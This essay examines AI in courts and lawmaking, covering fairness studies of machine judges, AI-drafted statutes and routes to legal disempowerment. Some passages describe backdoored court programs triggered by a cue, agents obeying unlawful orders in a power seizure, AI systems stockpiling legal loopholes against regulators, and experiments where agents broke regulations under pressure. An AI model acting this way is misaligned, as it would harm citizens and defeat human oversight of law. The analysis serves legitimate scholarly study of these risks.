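Richard Re and Alicia Solow-Niederman predict that AI will move courts from equitable justice, which leaves room for discretion, towards codified justice, and that people's idea of a good decision will change too. People who get used to quick and uniform rulings may come to see a judge's discretion as mere bias. Volokh, discussing a draft of their article, notes that companies that develop AI judges could encourage this view, because they will want to draw attention to the failings of human judges. Trust in the courts could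 fall as a result, although Re and Solow-Niederman concede that the courts may not deserve all the trust they have now. If they are right, a future survey that found people content with machine judges would be weak evidence in the machines' favour, because using them would have changed what people wanted.

### What people think is fair

*Having Your Day in Robot Court* (Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia, 2022) tested how people now see machine judges. The 1,710 American participants read a short story in which the decision always went against a man. He was denied a refund for a $2,500 camera, refused bail on a drugs charge, or given the maximum sentence for manslaughter. The versions differed in whether a person or an algorithm decided, whether the man had a hearing, and whether anyone could follow how the decision was reached. Every version described the decision-maker as highly competent. Participants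 rated, from 1 to 7, how far they agreed that the procedure was fair. A second study repeated the bail story with 5,086 people.

| Change to the story | Effect in first study | Effect in second study |
|---|---|---|
| An algorithm decides instead of a person | −0.47 | −0.58 |
| John has a hearing | +0.30 | +0.29 |
| People can follow how the decision came about | +0.31 | +0.30 |

The difference between human and machine was clear but modest: judging from the standard errors, about a quarter of the typical spread in people's ratings in the first study and a third in the second. A hearing and an understandable decision together raised ratings about as much as using an algorithm lowered them, so an algorithm that offered both scored about the same as a person who offered neither. A person who offered both still scored higher. In these stories, a decision was understandable if anyone could trace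 it through a flowchart. An LLM has no such flowchart, so a court that used an LLM could not make its decisions understandable in the same way.

The kind of case mattered more than who decided it. The figures in the first study imply an average of about 4.4 for an algorithm that sentenced John for manslaughter and about 3.6 for a human arbitrator who refused him a refund. Readers may have had less sympathy for a bank robber, and they may also trust a court, even an automated one, more than arbitration that a shop's terms impose.

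In Chen and colleagues' second study, doubts about the algorithm's accuracy accounted for 29% of the gap and doubts about its thoroughness for 27%. John's chance to voice his arguments accounted for only 2%. These shares depend on unverifiable assumptions, but they suggest that the gap could shrink if people came to think machines were more accurate. The gap may already have changed, since the data were collected in 2020 and 2021, before ChatGPT was released.

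Later work supports the general pattern. In *Fair governance with humans and machines* (2023), Yoan Hermstrüwer and Pascal Langenbach used stories about policing, school admissions and refugee relocation. People rated fully automated decisions least fair, and those in which a person was heavily involved but used a machine's predictions most fair. A review by the National Center for State Courts (NCSC, 2023) reports that people inside and outside the legal professions are more accepting of AI that only gathers the initial information.

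These ratings matter because research in legal psychology suggests that people are more likely to obey the law when they think its procedures are fair. But a procedure can seem fair without being legitimate. In the camera and bail stories, a hearing raised the ratings even though John lost anyway and nothing showed that the decision-maker had considered what he said. A government could get the same improvement from a sham hearing, as long as nobody found out. Chen and colleagues cite Fuller's view that the distinctive feature of adjudication is the affected party's right to present proofs and arguments. That right matters only if the arguments can change the result. Suttle and Lillis found that arguments can change a model's decision, sometimes too easily, so a machine could perhaps offer a real hearing, though the ratings would not show whether it had.

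### Whether a vote cures a machine's draft

With legislation, the right to decide usually matters most. People who dislike a new tax are expected to pay it because their elected representatives passed it after a public debate, and a later majority can repeal it. The water meter ordinance in Porto Alegre met most of these conditions. The councillors voted for it, anybody could read it, and their successors can repeal it. But the debate was deficient, because the councillors did not know that a chatbot had made some of the choices in the text.

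However, legislators have rarely written their own laws. In Britain, a government office of specialist lawyers has drafted bills since 1869. Lobbyists write many American bills. In 2019, USA Today, The Arizona Republic and the Center for Public Integrity reported that over eight years state legislators had introduced at least 10,000 bills copied almost entirely from model legislation, and that more than 2,100 had become law. If a law were illegitimate whenever someone outside the legislature wrote it, many existing laws would be illegitimate.

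On Raz's account, a legislator who votes for a bill she has not read intends the text to become law with the meaning that people in her legal culture would give it. On this view, the bill can still be her act, because she relies on a shared way of reading that others can check. But if courts came to read statutes through a particular model, she would have voted for whatever meaning that model gave the text.

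The vote also works better with some drafters than with others. A government lawyer drafts on instructions and can explain why she wrote "may" instead of "must", and a minister answers for her work. A lobbyist is less trustworthy, but opponents who know his client have some idea which provisions might favour it. A model has no client in this sense, so its leanings are harder to predict, and opponents may be checking the draft with the same model that wrote it. Kolt warns of a "legal monoculture", in which agents that draft legislation and agents that decide cases run on the same few underlying models. An error that these models tend to miss could then survive drafting, the opposition's review and the court's interpretation.

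A final vote can therefore make a machine-drafted law legitimate if the representatives had a real opportunity to find and change the important choices in it. This is easy for a short by-law. The council's lawyer could attach a page listing each choice in plain words, such as "disabled visitors need a permit, which the council may refuse", and the councillors could vote separately on the doubtful ones. Legislators given a 900-page bill full of special cases can only accept or reject it as a whole. The power to repeal is a limited safeguard, because somebody must first notice the harmful clause and then win a majority against it.

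### Changes that nobody votes on

Repeal is even less useful against a change that no legislature made. Suppose a statute cuts a claimant's benefit for missing an appointment without good reason, and an agency uses a company's model to judge 50,000 excuses a year. The model accepts 60% of them until the company updates it, perhaps to make it less easily swayed by users, and the new version accepts 50%. The agency then makes 5,000 more benefit cuts a year under the same statute, and the company may not know that its update affected benefits. Courts also change how they read statutes, but they publish their judgments, which the parties can appeal and the legislature can override.

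Volokh also worries about deliberate interference. An AI company could be a frequent litigant, and its managers could order a program that decided cases normally until it met some cue in a case that mattered to them. He suggests keeping several suppliers in business, having their programs vote on cases, and testing new versions about every three years. Commercial models change much faster. Google withdrew Gemini 3 Pro before Suttle and Lillis had finished testing it. Having several suppliers would protect a court against sabotage by one of them, but less well against shared mistakes, like those that all six of Arbel and Hoffman's models made about the same contracts.

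A state could gain more control by running its own copy of an open model, whose developer publishes the numbers that training produced. It could keep that copy fixed, publish the prompts, and treat any replacement like a new regulation, which the legislature could debate and block. This would end silent updates, although the model would still reflect the developer's training choices. The fixed model would also fall behind the best commercial ones and make mistakes that they would avoid. Accepting some of those mistakes could still be reasonable, because most countries would rather appoint their own judges than rent better ones from a company that could replace them overnight.

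## How humans could lose control of a legal system

A country that runs its own fixed copy of a model in its courts controls that tool, but it could still lose control of its legal system if people no longer had much influence over the content of laws and how officials or machines apply them. This loss, called legal disempowerment, could happen by seizure or by gradual dependence. In a seizure, somebody takes legal power against the rules at an identifiable moment, for example by using machines to enforce decrees that the courts have struck down. Under gradual dependence, the authorized people still sign every law and judgment but no longer decide their content. If Harari's prediction about words comes true, it will probably happen through gradual dependence.

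### Seizing power without soldiers or clerks

People who seize power need others to carry out their orders. In August 1991, during the coup against Mikhail Gorbachev, an elite KGB unit refused to storm the Russian parliament building, and the coup collapsed within a day. A new ruler also needs clerks to register his decrees and judges to apply them. According to Hart, the decrees become law only if officials accept them as law.

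AI agents could remove this obstacle by doing the officials' work. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, point out that police and soldiers can refuse orders, and that a government which treats them or their families too badly risks a revolt. Automated forces would weaken both restraints. O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *AI Agents Must Follow the Law*, conclude that a government should verify that agents will obey the law, even when somebody instructs them not to, before giving them any official power.

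For a seizure of this kind to succeed, agents would first have to take over much of the state's clerical and coercive work. They would have to obey whoever controlled them, even when the orders were unlawful, and courts, army units and crowds would have to be too weak to resist. Agencies already use software to select taxpayers and draft letters, and in experiments agents have broken legal rules at a manager's request. The rest is speculative, because no government has handed its police or courts to agents that could run them without people. Kolt thinks agents might also escape human control and enforce the law for their own purposes, but this further assumes that they would have such purposes and that nobody could switch them off.

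### Subjects, users and makers of law

Dependence on AI could grow out of ordinary business. In *Superintelligence and Law*, Kolt describes a start-up whose founder uses AI agents instead of staff. One agent collects market data from websites, another searches patents for ideas, and a third writes the forecasts for investors. The agents may breach a website's terms, copy a protected invention or mislead the investors. The law places no duties on the agents, but in practice they comply with it or break it, so Kolt calls them de facto subjects of law.

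Agents also use the law. The data agent may need a contract to buy figures that are not public, and if the seller fails to deliver, the start-up may have to sue. An agent cannot sue in its own name, but it could find a person to act for it, and agents can already hire people through websites for tasks in the physical world. Agents make and enforce law when they draft statutes, write judgments or issue fines, as governments in the United Arab Emirates and the United States have begun to plan.

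People have always both made laws and lived under them. A legislator who votes on tax bills also pays taxes and signs contracts. But she is one of several hundred, voters can remove her, and she will have to live under the law after she leaves office. If copies of one model drafted data protection law, advised companies on it and judged complaints under it, a single developer's training choices would affect all three.

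Dependence on machines could turn into loss of control by at least six routes. In the table, links are "observed" if somebody has documented them in an institution or an experiment, "extrapolated" if they would follow if present trends continued, and "speculative" if they depend on something nobody has yet seen.

| Route | Observed | Extrapolated | Speculative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unreadable law | Nobody can read all the rules in force | Cheap drafting makes laws longer | Nobody can check a model's reading of the law |
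| Shared models | Models make some of the same mistakes | Legislatures, agencies and courts use the same few models | An error survives every check and becomes settled law |
| AI writing its own rules | Models helped to write a document that guides their behaviour | Models draft public rules about AI | Models tilt those rules in their own favour |
| Loopholes | People find old flaws that disrupt governments | AI finds flaws faster than legislatures fix them | AI systems save up flaws to use against regulators |
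| Legal personhood | Companies own property, sue and lobby | Some legislature gives AI systems similar rights | AI-owned wealth reshapes the law |
| States that need people less | Some oil-rich governments answer less to citizens | AI replaces much of the labour that states tax | Elected governments stop responding to voters |

### Rules that people cannot follow

Fuller's 1964 book *The Morality of Law* tells the story of King Rex, who sets out to reform his country's law and fails in eight ways. He decides cases without general rules, keeps his rules secret, applies them to the past, writes them obscurely, lets them contradict one another, demands the impossible, changes them constantly, and ignores them when he judges cases. Fuller held that a ruler who failed completely in any one of these ways would have no legal system, because people cannot guide their conduct by rules they cannot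 learn, understand or obey.

Kolt fears that superhuman lawmakers would repeat several of Rex's failures. These lawmakers could change rules faster than people can learn them, or give reasons that only other machines can follow. They could set standards of care that no human can meet, such as a duty to watch for an enormous number of risks. Rules that adapted to each situation in real time would be neither general nor public, and Kolt argues that they would amount to arbitrary power.

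Suppose the town council let a model reset the park by-law every ten minutes, according to the crowds and the weather. Ms Reed rides in lawfully at 2.05 p.m., and at 2.10 the model bans scooters of more than 12 kilograms. If nobody tells her, the council has repeated Rex's mistake. But rules can change quickly without breaking Fuller's requirements, provided that people hear of each change in time to comply. Variable speed limits on English motorways change within minutes, and drivers can obey them because overhead signs display the current limit. An app could notify Ms Reed that she must get off and push. She would then be following the app as cyclists once followed the sign at the gate, with no practical way to check whether it was right.

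A legal duty might also be possible for some people to meet but not others. If a product safety rule required every shop to compare its stock each morning with thousands of new accident reports, a chain with good software could comply, but a corner shop without it would break the law every day. Such a law would, in effect, require people to use AI. However, Kolt acknowledges that machine-made law might contain fewer contradictions.

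Nobody can read all the law even now. The American Code of Federal Regulations has roughly 190,000 pages, which would take a full-time reader about three years at two minutes a page. People still control the law because a lawyer can find the pages that matter to her client, read them herself and argue about them in front of a judge who reads them too. Kulveit and colleagues imagine a further stage, in which AI systems draft laws for other machines and citizens can't understand or navigate the rules without AI. Schneier and Sanders predict more detailed laws, which could be a step towards that stage, but the same models could also help a legislature shorten its statutes. People would lose control only when lawyers and judges could no longer read the relevant pages themselves and had to rely on one model to check another.

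### One model in many offices

Using one model to check another works much better if the two make different mistakes. Suppose the drafters of a bill, the opposition and the courts each use a different model, and each model misses one legal error in ten. If the misses are independent, one error in 1,000 gets past all three. If the models all miss the same errors, one in ten gets through. Because only a handful of companies make the best models, Kolt expects a legal monoculture, which would carry this danger.

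There is already some evidence that models make the same mistakes. Arbel and Hoffman's six models were wrong about hidden contract terms 13% of the time. If their errors had been independent, all six would have been wrong together on about one contract in 200,000, but they were all wrong on five out of 119. Part of this overlap must come from contracts with unusual terms, which would have misled anybody, but it is far too large to be chance. But models gave conflicting advice on breaking contracts, so a state could keep some variety by buying from several companies. It would have to choose them for their differences, and procurement offices usually look for the best price or the highest score.

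Human lawyers also share errors, since many of them studied the same textbooks. But a judge who disagrees can write a dissent, and younger judges with other views eventually replace older ones. When courts share one AI model, there is no second model to disagree with it.

A related worry is that models will help write the rules that bind them. Kolt finds an early case at Anthropic, which published a new "constitution" in January 2026 describing how Claude should behave. The document lists several Claude models as contributors alongside five employees, and the models wrote first drafts of some of the text. The example is modest because the document is not law, the company invited the models to help, and it could reject whatever they wrote.

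Public rules could soon raise the same problem. The US Department of Transportation, which regulates driverless cars, planned to draft regulations with Google's Gemini. If it used Gemini for a rule on driverless cars, a Google model would be helping to write the law for Waymo, which has the same parent company as Google. The model could favour Waymo without any plan to do so, because its training might have left it with a tendency to describe Google's products favourably. It is not known whether such a bias exists, but the department could test for it by asking for the same rule twice, once for Waymo's technology and once for a rival's.

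Human lawmakers also have conflicts of interest, and constitutions sometimes address them. Under the 27th Amendment to the US Constitution, a law that changes the pay of members of Congress cannot take effect until after the next House election. A legislature could similarly require that people draft the rules about AI, or at least that no company's model draft the rules that govern that company.

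### Searching the law for flaws

An AI system can also gain influence over law it did not write, by finding what the drafters overlooked. Kolt quotes a 2021 thought experiment by Bruce Schneier, in which someone gives an AI system the world's financial information and every law, and tells it to make as much profit as legally possible. Schneier expected the system to find new loopholes, including some that people would never notice because they could not understand them.

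In *Legal Zero-Days*, Sadler and Sherburn (2025) discuss legal flaws that disrupt government. Their main example is Australia's dual citizenship crisis. Its constitution had barred dual citizens from parliament since 1901, but in 2017 several members were found to hold a second citizenship, often without knowing it. The deputy prime minister lost his seat, the government lost its majority for some weeks, and the problem took about 18 months to resolve. Sadler and Sherburn fear that an AI system could collect such flaws and use them to paralyse regulators at a critical moment.

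The Australian case shows that an old clause can do a lot of damage, but it does not show people losing control. The High Court decided who was disqualified, by-elections filled the empty seats, and the deputy prime minister regained his seat within weeks. The part of the argument about machines has less support. Sadler and Sherburn tested six models from mid-2025 on flaws that lawyers had planted in legislation, and the best model found only about one in ten, with a wide margin of error. Current models may do much better, so the result is a poor guide to the present risk.

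The danger depends on how fast people find loopholes and how fast the legislature closes them. Suppose tax advisers find ten loopholes a year and the legislature closes ten. If AI helps the advisers find 40 a year and the legislature still closes ten, 150 will be open after five years. A legislature could use AI to search every bill for loopholes before voting on it, at little cost, but this would not help with the statutes it has already passed.

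The legislature could also rely more on standards. Since 2013 Britain has had a general rule that lets the tax authority cancel the advantage from abusive arrangements, including ones that nobody foresaw. The rule closes many gaps at once, but it works only on schemes that officials have noticed, and someone then has to judge whether they are abusive. If officials or judges left that judgement to a model too, the legislature would be replacing one kind of dependence with another.

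### Property and lawsuits without an owner

An AI system that could own property and sue would no longer need a company or a person to act for it. Companies are already legal persons, but humans run them. The legal scholars Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein propose giving advanced AI systems some of the same private rights, such as making contracts and holding property. They propose this partly for safety, arguing that a system that can gain from trade and has something to lose would have less reason to fight people. This assumes AI systems would respond to such incentives roughly as people do.

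Kolt worries that the plan could backfire. Legal recognition helped companies to accumulate wealth, and some used that wealth to shape the law in their favour. AI systems with property could do the same, and they would not retire or die. Legislatures would first have to grant AI systems legal recognition, and few seem eager to do so now. Idaho and Utah have passed laws against recognising AI as a legal person.

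There may be ways around such laws. The legal scholar Shawn Bayern has argued that somebody could set up an American limited liability company, bind it in its founding agreement to follow a program's decisions, and then withdraw as its only member. It is doubtful that this would work for long, since many states dissolve a company that has had no members for 90 days. Veitch (2025) argues in *Algorithmic A-Legality* that agents controlling digital money on decentralised networks have power that is neither legal nor illegal, because the software is not a legal person and punishment does not deter it. That underestimates what courts can do to the people and companies around the software. Courts can order a company to stop hosting it, forbid an exchange to convert its money, and punish people who knowingly work for it, so an agent would escape the law only if it needed no such help.

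### States that need people less

Kulveit and colleagues argue that governments keep law responsive to people for two reasons: explicit mechanisms such as elections, and the state's dependence on people to pay taxes, serve in the army and staff its offices. A state that needs educated workers and willing soldiers has reason to build schools and grant rights. If AI did most of the work, the state would raise its revenue from other sources and lose that reason. Elections might continue, but politicians might increasingly ask AI systems which laws to pass, how to word them and what the existing law is.

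Laws set out what the state owes each person and how that person can claim it. If AI drafts and interprets those laws, people working in the legal system lose discretion, and people outside it may no longer understand it. A kitchen hand who cannot understand the rules about his benefit also cannot show that the state has broken them. Competition between countries could push governments to give AI this role even if none of them wanted to, because a state that kept people in every office might fall behind one that did not.

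The main historical evidence for the theory comes from "rentier" states, which live on income such as oil revenue and can afford to tax their citizens lightly. Many of these are autocracies. But political scientists dispute whether oil is the cause, and Norway was a democracy before it found oil in 1969 and still is one. Rich democracies that adopt AI may turn out more like Norway. Pensioners also fit the theory poorly. They do little paid work and seldom serve in armies, yet governments take great care not to upset them, because they vote.

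Kulveit and colleagues could answer that pensioners live among workers and soldiers who expect to grow old, and that Norway still needed Norwegians to run its ministries and its oil industry. The central question is whether voting would still constrain governments that needed nothing else from voters, and no country has tested this. Some earlier steps in the scenario can be measured, however. Kulveit and colleagues report that workers' share of American national income has stayed near 60% for more than a century, so their scenario should change that share long before it changes the law.

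### How fast institutions give way

Hartzog and Silbey (2025), in *How AI Destroys Institutions*, think the damage has already begun, and they call current AI "a death sentence for civic institutions". In their view, AI systems erode expertise, cut decision-making short and isolate people from one another, while institutions such as courts and universities depend on people who question each other and adapt.

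The claim about expertise has some support from medicine. In 2025 Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues studied Polish doctors who had started using AI to spot growths during bowel examinations. When working without AI, the doctors found at least one growth in 28.4% of patients before the change and in 22.4% after it. The study was not a randomised trial, so other changes may have contributed to the drop. Still, it suggests how a court could lose the ability to take its work back from AI, because clerks who have only ever corrected drafts may struggle to write one when the system fails.

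Calling AI a death sentence goes far beyond this evidence. The legal scholar Andrew Perlman, who has argued elsewhere that generative AI could widen access to legal services, published a response in January 2026, and Jotwell reviewed the two pieces together. The effect on expertise must depend on how an institution uses the tools. A judge who writes her own decision and then asks a model to find contradictions keeps practising her skill. A tenant who can use AI to understand a letter from her landlord's lawyer is less isolated from the legal system than before.

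The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor give a different reason to doubt a collapse. Their 2025 essay "AI as Normal Technology" argues that inventing a capability takes far less time than putting it to use. Factories took about 40 years to get much benefit from electricity because owners had to redesign the buildings and retrain the workers. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to spread slowly where mistakes have serious consequences, and much human work to consist of supervising it. People would keep control partly because organisations, laws and habits change slowly.

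Courts have adopted AI fairly slowly so far. Most of the federal judges who answered the Northwestern survey had tried it by late 2025, but fewer than a quarter used it every week. The Emirati drafting system was also still unfinished 19 months after its announcement. Slow adoption only gives people more time to act, which helps only if they use it. Robodebt also shows that an agency can automate quickly when the savings are attractive and the people who bear the mistakes have little power. Organisations have less reason to be cautious about errors that don't hurt them, such as when a draft nobody read harms a claimant who does not appeal.

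### Making machines obey the law

If agents are going to do official work, one remedy is to build agents that refuse to break the law. O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Law-Following AI*, propose this for agents that can do computer-based work as well as human experts. They model the proposal on the law of agency, the rules for people who act on somebody else's behalf. A delivery driver who speeds on his employer's orders is still guilty of speeding. As *The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025) summarises the proposal, agents should reject illegal actions even when these would benefit the people they work for. An army of such agents could refuse an illegal order, as the KGB unit did.

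It is doubtful that current agents would refuse. In *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?*, Okamoto, Erol and Erol (2026) had twelve models act as a company's purchasing assistant and choose a toner supplier. A state regulation required the supplier to have an environmental certificate. The cheapest certified supplier charged $5,200 and the cheapest uncertified one $2,800. When the instructions simply stated the requirement, ten models obeyed it every time, and the other two obeyed it in 96% and 83% of trials.

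The researchers then added that an audit was unlikely and that the fine was $2,400. Gemini 3 Flash's compliance fell from 100% to 34%, and compliance by Gemma 4, another Google model, fell to 48%. The fine equals the difference in price between the two suppliers, so a company that cared only about money would gain by breaking the rule unless it was certain to be caught. Some models behaved like that company, but others, such as Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 Flash, still treated the regulation as binding. Holmes said that a "bad man" cares only about what the law will do to him, while Hart thought that a legal system needs people who accept its rules as a standard for their own conduct. Kolt hopes that developers can build agents that treat the law as Hart described, but admits that a machine that accepted the law would be hard to tell from one that only behaved well in tests.

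Pressure from managers caused large failures in all twelve models, which matters most for an agent that is supposed to refuse its boss. Across all conditions, compliance ranged from 43.5% to 89.5%. The models' written reasoning mentioned the rule in 96% of violations, so a person who read that reasoning could catch most violations. Anyone can download ten of the twelve models, and the strongest commercial models might do better.

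*Copyright-Bench* (Hui, Bloomfield and Kolt, 2026) tested leading commercial models released up to December 2025. Agents chose pictures for websites, T-shirts and slides from a collection in which half the pictures were free to use and half were under copyright. They could tell them apart only by opening each file's description. With neutral instructions, agents and humans broke copyright about equally often. A reminder to respect copyright reduced the agents' violations, but they still chose protected pictures far more often than people given the same reminder. Perhaps the models accepted the instruction but did not always check whether a picture was protected.

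*Bye-bye, Bluebook?* (2025) draws a more pessimistic conclusion from models' mistakes with the Bluebook, the American manual of legal citation. It argues that if models cannot follow fixed rules about punctuation and abbreviations, they seem unlikely to follow contested bodies of law. The comparison seems a little unfair, because an agent can misplace a comma in a citation and still recognise an order to forge a signature.

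*Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (Kolt, Caputo and colleagues, 2026) describes three ways developers could use law to guide AI systems. They could use the content of law to set what the systems may do, apply legal methods of interpretation to unclear instructions, and copy legal structures such as a trustee's duty of loyalty. Law is attractive for this purpose because elected bodies make it in public, whereas companies write most of the documents that now guide their models. The researchers call legal compliance a lower bound, because plenty of harmful conduct is lawful. They also warn against agents that never resist an unjust law.

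That warning also applies to seizures of power. In March 1933 the German parliament voted to let Hitler's cabinet make laws without it, after the police had arrested many of the Communist members. A law-following AI agent in the civil service would have had to decide whether that vote was valid. If it had relied on the official record, it would have started helping the new government the next morning.

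The deepest problem is that AI agents may obey laws written by other agents, which Kolt calls "dizzyingly circular". People could avoid this by keeping control of a small core of law, including the constitution, serious crimes and the rules about who may change the rules. Anthropic's chief executive has said that every AI model's constitution could be required to begin with a special section that takes precedence, and Kolt suggests that this section could consist of law. Kolt and colleagues also want independent testers to check agents before and after release, and access to the instructions that companies give agents. Kolt considers using AI to check whether more advanced AI complies with the law, but this would bring back the problem of AI systems making the same mistakes.

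Even a core that humans wrote would have doubtful cases. Suppose every delivery company in the town uses law-following agents to plan its routes, and the agents all interpret "No vehicles in the park" as covering electric scooters. The couriers stay out, so the wardens have nobody to stop and no magistrate hears the question. Ms Reed got a court's answer because she rode in and refused to pay. An agent could ask a person what to do in such cases, but if agents always took the safe reading, the by-law would in practice ban electric scooters without a court having decided that it does.
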